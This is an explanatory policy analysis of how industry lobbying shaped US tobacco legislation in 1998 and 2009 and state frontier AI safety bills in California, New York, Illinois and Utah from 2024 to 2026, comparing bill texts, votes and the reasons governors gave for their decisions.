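In June 1997 the big cigarette companies reached a settlement with the attorneys general of 40 states, who were suing them over the cost of treating smokers. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept limits on advertising. In return they would get protection from many lawsuits, which only Congress could give them.

Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, asked John McCain to produce a bill in the Commerce Committee. Time's *Up in Smoke* reports that Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, a tobacco state, hated the bill but advised Lott to move the process along rather than be run over by it. McCain's committee approved it by 19 votes to 1. By then it was much tougher on the companies than the settlement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* says that it added $1.10 to the price of a pack, gave the FDA more power than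 the settlement had, and made the advertising limits compulsory. It replaced immunity from lawsuits with an $8 billion annual cap on what the companies could have to pay.

The companies withdrew, saying the bill would bankrupt them. In May the Senate voted 61 to 37 against killing an amendment that also removed the cap, which left the industry with no reason to want any version of the bill.

The industry's advertisements hardly mentioned smoking. They called the bill a huge tax increase that would pay for bigger government, which was partly true, since smokers would have paid the $1.10. CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* puts the cost of the campaign at $40 million and says the campaign overwhelmed the advertisements of health groups such as the American Cancer Society. The Monitor gives $50 million. McCain told the Senate it was $100 million, but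 added "so I am told", according to the Congressional Record (1998). The US Chamber of Commerce also ran advertisements, which attacked the lawyers who stood to earn fees from the legislation, according to California Healthline's *Tobacco*.

Meanwhile, senators added tax cuts and anti-drug programmes to the bill. Some of these additions won votes for the bill, but they also helped Lott argue that the Senate had lost sight of teenage smoking. On 17 June a motion to end debate got 57 votes to 42, three short of the 60 it needed, according to Voteview. A second vote that day fell seven short, and the bill failed.

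The Los Angeles Times' *Smiles in a Smoky Room* (1998), an editorial, concluded that tobacco money had bought the bill's defeat. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Strong Link Shown Between Senate…* found that senators who consistently opposed the bill had received far more from the industry than those who supported it. But companies give to politicians who already agree with them, and senators from tobacco-growing states had their own reasons to vote no. The votes on ending debate don't show a simple effect of the advertising either. Six days earlier, with the campaign well under way, only 43 senators had voted to end debate, though some who voted against doing so probably just wanted time for more amendments.

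Newspaper reports of a closed meeting held hours before the final vote provide better evidence. McConnell reportedly told Republican senators that the companies would run advertisements supporting those who voted to kill the bill. Such a promise could easily move three votes. It worked only because of the 60-vote rule, without which the industry would have needed to win over at least eight more senators.

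In November 1998 four tobacco companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement limited advertising but gave the FDA no new powers. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes under existing law, so only Congress could grant it.

### Why Philip Morris changed sides

In June 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, by 79 votes to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House. It gave the FDA power over the ingredients, labels and marketing of tobacco products, but the agency could not ban cigarettes or require the removal of all their nicotine. Philip Morris, which sold about half of the country's cigarettes, supported the bill. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's best-selling brand.

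The company's position had begun to change in the late 1990s. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of its internal documents, attributes this to unprecedented losses in court and collapsing public opinion. A company that expects to be regulated anyway gains more by helping to write the rules. A 1999 internal presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on questions such as how to measure less harmful cigarettes, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*.

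The law also suited the market leader. Advertising helps smaller brands win customers from larger ones, so limits on it tend to freeze market shares. Big sellers also have lower fixed costs per pack. If meeting the FDA's requirements cost every company $50 million a year, one selling 8 billion packs would pay about 0.6 cents a pack, and one selling 1.6 billion would pay about 3 cents. New products needed the FDA's approval, while those already on sale in early 2007 could stay on the market.

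The Act also preempts state law. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critical analysis of the Act, explains that it bars states from setting their own standards for the product, though they keep their rules on fire safety. States had used this power to require cigarettes less likely to start fires, while the industry blocked federal action. The Act also tells the FDA to consider whether a standard is technically achievable and whether it would create a black market, which gives companies grounds to sue. Philip Morris did not support regulation in general. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how it had earlier worked through trade associations and other businesses to fight a Massachusetts rule on disclosing ingredients.

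A split of this kind makes it harder for opponents to call a rule unworkable, because the biggest company says it can comply. It also gives legislators who worry about looking hostile to business an excuse to vote yes, and it leaves less money on the opposing side. But Philip Morris had been asking for FDA regulation since about 2001, and no law passed for eight years. The Senate passed a version by 78 to 15 in 2004, and House negotiators removed it from the final bill. The House passed another in 2008, but the Bush administration threatened a veto and the Senate never voted. The bill became law in 2009 under Barack Obama, who had cosponsored it as a senator. The split probably made the majorities larger and the law friendlier to Philip Morris, but the bill still needed a president who would sign it.

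The remaining opponents went to court. The FDA chose nine graphic warnings for cigarette packs in 2011, and an appeals court struck them down the next year on free speech grounds. The agency issued 11 new ones in 2020, and *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that manufacturers were still winning postponements in December 2022.

The table compares the fights on the features that seem to have mattered most. The 1998 tobacco bill failed despite expert support, and industry won every fight in which it was united.

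| | Opponents | Expert opinion | Preemption | Split in the industry | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene splicing, 1977–78 | Many universities and scientific societies, well organised | Moved from alarm to reassurance, with some dissent | Universities wanted to override local rules; Kennedy and environmental groups did not | Partial: many scientists accepted the House bill, some wanted no law | No statute; NIH relaxed its guidelines |
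| Derivatives, 1998–2000 | A few large dealers, with the Treasury, Federal Reserve and SEC on their side | Senior regulators opposed Born | The 2000 Act overrode state gambling laws and put no federal rules in their place | None | Moratorium, then a ban on regulation until 2010 |
| Tobacco, 1998 | A handful of companies, plus business allies | Health groups in favour | A side issue; the main fight was over lawsuits and price | None among the largest companies | Three votes short of ending debate |
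| Tobacco, 2009 | The largest company's rivals | Most health groups in favour, some critical of the terms | States lost the power to set most product standards | Philip Morris in favour, its main rivals against | Passed, followed by years of lawsuits |

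## Why did California reject one AI safety bill and pass another a year later?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, got two frontier AI safety bills through the California Legislature, one in 2024 and one in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The final Senate votes were almost identical, at 30 to 9 and 29 to 8, so the question is mostly why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other.

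### The two bills compared

The table sets the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed, beside *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power; also very large fine-tuning runs | Over 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Companies covered | Every developer of such a model, plus operators of large computing clusters | Every frontier developer, but the main duties fall only on those with over $500 million in revenue |
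| Safety duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release or use if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, mostly for events that cause harm; 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
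| Liability | The Attorney General could recover damages, including punitive damages | Civil penalties only |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models; a state agency updates the thresholds | The Department of Technology recommends changes to the Legislature |

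SB 1047 set a standard of conduct that a court could apply. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, and the company adds a filter and prepares to release the model. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release, arguing that the filter was not enough. Under SB 53, the company complies by adding a filter if its safety framework says that is how it will respond.

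The penalties differ about as much. For a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, SB 1047 allowed fines of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that only failed to publish its safety plan risked a court order but no fine. SB 53 is stricter here, since a large developer can owe up to $1 million for a missing document. It also requires a public report with each new frontier model.

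### How SB 1047 reached the governor

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and LegiScan record every vote on the two bills.

| Stage | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senate policy committees | 9–0, 11–0 | 13–0, 13–0 |
| Senate Appropriations | 5–0 | 6–0 |
| Senate floor | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly policy committees | 8–0, 9–1 | 12–0, 10–0 |
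| Assembly Appropriations | 11–3 | 11–1 |
| Second privacy committee vote | None | 12–1 |
| Assembly floor | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

Some accounts give lower Assembly vote counts, such as 41 to 9 for SB 1047 in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Assembly members can add their votes after the first tally.

SB 1047 went through ten amended versions. In June, Wiener responded to complaints from open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify. He limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train and clarified that a developer did not have to be able to shut down copies outside its control.

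The largest rewrite of the bill came in August, at the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic had written to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, on 23 July, signalling that it could support the bill if she and Wiener changed it. The company wanted to drop the proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limit penalties for developers whose models had not yet caused harm. It also objected to a rule on uniform pricing and to one requiring computing providers to verify their customers' identities.

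Wiener made most of the changes Anthropic wanted. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the amendments. They removed the Frontier Model Division and the pricing rule, and limited fines to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. They kept the customer checks. Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and they had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model would have no duties under the bill.

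Wiener acknowledged that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. He told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom. A dated letter, matching changes in the text and his admission are together about the strongest evidence of influence there can be. Anthropic wanted a bill it could accept, while most of the other companies wanted no bill.

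### The campaign over SB 1047

Three nonprofits sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their best argument was that the bill required little of the companies. Senator Wiener's office said it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, supported it. Ari Kagan, co-founder of an AI startup, told lawmakers that California needed the bill to prevent an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl, LAist reported.

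OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should make the rules. Wiener replied that he would probably not have proposed the bill if Congress had acted, but that Congress was paralysed. He added that companies had also threatened to leave over California's 2018 privacy and net neutrality laws but had not done so. Encina Advisors (2024), an economic analysis circulated by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that AI companies would find it attractive to move to another state.

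Meta had the most specific objection. It publishes the weights of its Llama models, and Llama 3 had 20 million downloads by August. A company cannot recall a model once its weights are public, yet SB 1047 would have required the company to take reasonable care over what modified copies might do. Supporters thought this duty was justified because a dangerous model that nobody can recall needs the most care before release. But Meta's strategy depended on open release, and the duty could have meant keeping its best models private.

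Some of the opposition's claims were misleading. Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator warned founders that they could go to prison if they failed to foresee how others would misuse their models. The bill's perjury clause applied only to people who deliberately lied to the state, and the August amendments removed it.

Eight California Democrats in the House then asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. One of them, Ro Khanna, was by 2026 planning his own bill to ban self-improving models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed". Her criticism was harder for Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to dismiss than a letter from Meta, because she was the most powerful Democrat in his state.

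In Anthropic's second letter, on 21 August, its chief executive Dario Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. Some newspapers counted this as support. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted a few days later that California should "probably" pass the bill. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign it. They wrote that companies could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe dangers and guard against them. Many were contradicting their own employers' claim that the bill was unworkable, although the signatories were a tiny fraction of the staff at those companies.

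Each side also had a poll. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) says that 77% of Californians supported SB 1047. That figure matches a survey for the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, which asked about a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against. Its question described a new agency of "state bureaucrats" that could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars, though the bill would have covered only startups that had spent at least $10 million on computing power for a single model. Few respondents had probably heard of the bill before being polled, so the gap mostly reflects the wording. A pro-regulation group's polls, which presented arguments from both sides, found majorities in favour. The public probably leaned towards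 the bill, but not as heavily as its supporters claimed.

The spending figures are even less informative about this bill. Facebook and Google together reported spending nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in early 2024, but that total covered dozens of bills.

### Newsom's reasons and the rival explanation

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". He wrote that regulation had to be based on evidence, but he accepted that there was a problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

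Supporters found the objection about small models strange, since opponents had spent months saying the bill covered too much. The blogger thezvi argued that Newsom had it backwards in wanting to regulate how people use AI, because once a company has built a dangerous system, nobody can enforce restrictions on its users, let alone on the system itself.

SB 53 is a better test of Newsom's reasons because he signed it. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, takes no account of where a model is deployed, and places its main duties on fewer companies than SB 1047 would have. Newsom signed it even though the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had made his own earlier argument against it. The group, quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), warned that a threshold based on computing costs could end up "potentially excluding smaller models that pose significant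 real-world risks", and asked for one based on capabilities and context.

The size of the models therefore cannot have been the deciding objection. A more charitable reading is that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties it triggers are light. In that case, Newsom mainly objected to how heavy the duties were, which his veto message mentions only in the phrase about stringent standards.

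The rival explanation is that lobbying decided the veto. The Center for AI Policy wrote that the veto put corporate interests ahead of public safety. Newsom's remarks give this explanation some support. At a technology conference 12 days before the veto, he said he worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had been making the same argument, and the veto message does not mention open source. But academics with no product to protect were also making that argument.

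Similar wording is weak evidence that Newsom's message copied the Chamber's economic analysis. Both mention that California has 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, but that figure comes from a list in *Forbes*. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, uses the same figure to argue that the veto was a mistake.

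Records from inside the governor's office would be better evidence. If Newsom objected to the bill on its merits, memos from the spring of 2024 should show his staff raising the same problems before the campaign peaked. If pressure decided it, the records might show advisers recommending a signature, then reversing after calls from donors or from Pelosi. California's public records law exempts the governor's correspondence, so outsiders may not see these records for a long time.

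Newsom signed SB 53 even though the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Business Software Alliance and other trade groups appear on the official list of its opponents, so he does not just do what the industry's associations ask. He may still be unwilling to sign a bill that the largest developers, their investors and senior Democrats all oppose, a combination SB 53 did not face. Hall and Deardorff expected lobbyists to work on undecided officials only when the decision is public and its outcome uncertain. Newsom's situation in September 2024 fits that description well. The opponents' arguments probably influenced him, but there is no good evidence that their money did.

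The Legislature did not try to override the veto. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with the two-thirds majority needed for an override, but it passed the Assembly six votes short of that. California's legislators have not overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

### From the expert panel to SB 53

On the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) named three experts to help develop "responsible guardrails": the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 the month before, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, so there was some reason to expect the panel to set the subject aside.

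The panel published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. The report recommended a policy of "trust but verify", under which companies would disclose how they test for and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. It said there was growing evidence of dangers such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It did not endorse any bill.

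Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January and waited for the panel's report. When the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May, it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that SB 1047 had also included. That vote therefore doesn't show whether senators supported regulating developers. Three weeks after the final report, Wiener amended the bill in the Assembly to require safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports.

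The Assembly then made it weaker. An analysis dated 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists what had changed since the committee's vote in July and says that the purpose was "to address opposition concerns". The main cuts were these:

- The bill lost its independent audits, which would not have started until 2030 anyway.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
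- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The Attorney General lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Several kinds of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm.
- Companies could send their risk assessments for internal use of models to the state in confidence, rather than publish them.

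The analysis does not link specific cuts to specific opponents. Newsom's staff were also involved, since Wiener thanks the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation" in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Such direct negotiation makes a veto much less likely and the text partly Newsom's own.

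Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. Its co-founder Jack Clark praised the law for requiring transparency "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates", The Hill reported, although he still wanted a federal standard. OpenAI never formally endorsed it. In August the company had written to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had joined a federal testing agreement or signed the European Union's code of practice. The final law has a much narrower version of this idea, which lets the state accept a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules only if that standard is at least substantially equivalent. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed that provision, and Meta, which had also lobbied on the bill, called the law a positive step.

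### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which was again a sponsor of Wiener's bill. In August, as legislators were settling the text of SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena at the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who had written the overview of the 2024 amendments.

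Calvin made this public in October, after Newsom had signed the law. He said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Kwon answered that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Encode said it was not funded by Musk.

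OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether a business rival was paying for campaigns against it, but it is much harder to see why a case about corporate structure required a nonprofit's correspondence about a state safety bill. The subpoenas were a real burden for Encode, which had about three staff, while OpenAI had large law firms. There is no evidence that the subpoenas changed SB 53. Encode kept sponsoring the bill, and the dispute became public too late to affect the vote or the signing.

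### Weaker text, a different coalition or a new president

SB 53, the bill Newsom signed, left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, ban on unreasonably risky releases, shutdown requirement, audits and large fines. The theory that he signed it because it was weaker fits almost everything he did, including accepting the compute threshold he had criticised a year earlier and appointing a panel on the day he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He seems to have wanted a law of some kind, but a lighter one than SB 1047.

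The coalition changed less than it first appears. SB 1047 had more famous supporters, while SB 53's official list included the California Democratic Party, the state labour federation and the University of California. The trade associations opposed both bills. The main difference was that the biggest developers fought SB 53 less openly, and senior Democrats in Congress did not campaign against it. SB 53's weaker text explains much of this. Meta had little reason to campaign over open-source models, because the law did not make developers responsible for modified copies. The panel also gave Newsom some political cover that Wiener alone could not. In a joint statement for the signing, its three leaders, including Li, said the law moved towards their principles.

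National politics had also changed between the two bills. Newsom's veto message had relied partly on the federal AI Safety Institute, which was then writing guidance on national security risks. By September 2025, President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, the institute's name no longer included the word "safety", and the House had voted for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The California Governor's Office (2025) attacked Trump's bill when it announced the panel's final report, and its signing announcement said that SB 53 filled a gap left by the federal government. Opposing the federal government was also useful to Newsom, whom many Democrats expected to run for president.

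National politics probably made Newsom keener to sign something, but that was not enough to protect the stronger version of SB 53. Legislators removed its audit requirement, which would not have applied for another four years, after the proposed federal freeze on state laws had collapsed in the U.S. Senate and while California's leaders were presenting the state as the alternative to Trump. If national politics had been the main reason SB 53 passed, the audit requirement should have had a good chance of surviving. A record of whether Newsom's staff asked for the cut would be the best remaining evidence, but neither his office nor Wiener has published one.

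## What happened to AI safety bills in other US states?

California's SB 53 gave other states a text to copy. New York's governor used it to replace most of a stronger bill, Illinois built on it and added yearly independent audits, and Utah's House set aside a similar bill without voting on it. Colorado and Connecticut worked on broader laws that mostly cover everyday uses of AI such as hiring. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect. Connecticut passed narrower rules a year after a veto threat stopped a more ambitious bill.

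### The bill New York passed in June 2025

Alex Bores, a state Assembly member who used to work at the data company Palantir, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, with state senator Andrew Gounardes. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores thought AI companies had broken the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House. He sent the largest companies two drafts before introducing the bill. Some replied with detailed comments, but he says venture capital groups in California chose not to comment and then spent money to defeat the bill.

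Bores originally wanted a safety plan, an outside review of the plan, protection for employees who raise concerns, and reports of serious incidents. Lawmakers dropped the outside review and the employee protections before the final votes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office said New York labour law already covered most of the employee clause. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes that New York passed an audit requirement and then stripped it out under heavy industry influence. But the text lawmakers passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no audit clause.

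The RAISE Act, as passed, banned releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before, had a similar ban. The RAISE Act also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that a developer trains on the output of a larger one.

### The campaign for a veto

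That same month, NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. Its *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) argued that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules and put liability on the wrong people by holding developers responsible. The Chamber of Progress wrote that nobody had shown any urgency to act. Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed the campaign against the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one.

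The best lobbying figures are for the American Innovators Network, a group that Andreessen Horowitz backs. Transformer found that it signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other bills in the state. Its Google advertisements on the Act were shown more than six million times. Some of its Facebook advertisements gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

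Supporters included labour groups, some startups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the legislation, though polls on SB 1047 had shown that results depend heavily on how such questions are worded.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments" to a bill, signing the original in return for a promise that the legislature will pass agreed changes in the new year. Hochul could therefore use the threat of a veto to change almost anything in the text.

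In early December 2025, New York Governor Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with the wording of California's SB 53. Sources told Lapowsky that the message to legislators was "take it or leave it" (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that a veto looked likely if this was her final offer. Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC, supported copying California, arguing that if two large states had the same rules, the country would in effect have a national standard.

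Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, after the sponsors got a few provisions restored. The table shows the June bill, the California law she wanted to copy, and the final version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties fall on | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
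| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Distilled models | Covered if training cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury | Same as SB 53 |
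| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors presented the 72-hour reporting deadline as a major win. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) called it a significant reversal, since Hochul had proposed 15 days. But the final text keeps California's narrower list of incidents. If hackers stole a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the final law would not require a report, whereas the June bill would have required one within three days if the theft showed an increased risk.

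The revenue test also exempts some companies from the full set of duties. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory thought to be training large models without any revenue. The June bill would have imposed the full set on it if it had spent enough, but the final law, like California's, would impose only the lighter duties.

The sponsors' more valuable gain was probably a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It can write rules, including extra reporting requirements, and the large developers pay its costs. They must also file a disclosure statement every two years, and a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. California's law gives no regulator comparable powers. Lapowsky points out that large developers already had to follow most of the same rules in California, so copying that state's law would have added little except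 a second attorney general able to enforce them.

The state Senate approved the amendments 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), and Hochul signed them in March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May Gounardes introduced a bill that would make the new office set minimum standards for safety frameworks. The bill went to a committee, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026).

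### Did lobbying change Hochul's mind?

Hochul's own explanation was that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, because courts would have had to decide what an "unreasonable risk" was. But she asked to remove the release ban altogether, when she could have asked for a definition.

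The case that lobbying decided the outcome rests largely on timing and money. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had both recently held fundraisers for Governor Kathy Hochul. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an advertisement attacking Bores, by then a candidate for Congress, in the same week as her proposal. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared her. Her spokesperson said that donations have no effect on her decisions.

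The money came from both sides, though. Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, about as much as the American Innovators Network had committed to its lobbying contracts. Dayen's sources suggested that she had let the bill sit for months to collect from everyone. Hochul also didn't issue the veto that most industry groups had asked for. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, so Hochul's first offer went further than the group wanted.

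The evidence shows at most that Hochul wanted a law industry would accept and found one already in place in California. Tech:NYC had publicly asked for something close to that law, but a cautious governor could have decided to copy California without being asked.

### Illinois keeps the audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, follows the California and New York laws in requiring published safety plans and incident reports, and it protects whistleblowers. It adds a yearly compliance audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and some other duties start a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million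 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 on 27 May 2026, according to AnIntent (2026), which cites NBC News. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it. He signed it on 6 July. He said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling.

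OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it, mainly because they thought the audit came too early. That's a serious objection, because nobody certifies auditors for this kind of work and they have no agreed methods or standards to apply. An accountant checks a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for checking a plan to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

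The NYU Stern Center thought the argument was weak because companies and regulators have until 2028 to work out methods, and the auditor only has to check whether a company followed its own plan. The Center acknowledges that checking companies against their own plans creates a different problem. Some published plans make commitments so vague that no auditor could find a breach, such as saying that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice. A company that wants an easy audit now has a reason to write its plan that way. The Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

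Legislators in California and New York had dropped their audit clauses before the final votes. Illinois differed in at least three ways. Two of the largest developers endorsed the bill, which made it harder for trade groups to call the audit unworkable, much as Philip Morris's support had weakened the opposition of the other cigarette companies in 2009. Governor Pritzker was ready to sign, so the sponsors didn't have to weaken the bill to avoid a veto. Two large states had already enacted most of the other provisions, so opponents had little to attack except the audit.

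It is hard to say which of these three factors mattered most, since all were present at once. The companies' support may also have depended on the audit being modest. Letters between the companies and the bill's sponsors would show whether the companies asked for a narrower audit before endorsing the bill.

### Utah and the White House

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), used California's thresholds and 15-day reporting deadline, and added child protection plans for chatbots with at least a million monthly users. It was stricter than SB 53 in two ways. Companies would have had to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the whistleblower rules covered all of a developer's employees.

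A House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on 27 January, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 5 February the House "circled" the bill, setting it aside without a vote (FastDemocracy, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026). A week later the White House sent its memo to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is one sentence long and gives no legal reasons for the administration's position, which is that it is "categorically opposed" to the bill and considers it unfixable. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 3 March and filed it among the failed bills three days later.

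The Better Utah Institute's action record shows that the bill never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast reported that it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast may have confused it with another of Fiefia's bills, on companion chatbots, which passed the House 68 to 1 and failed in the Senate 12 to 15, according to PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026).

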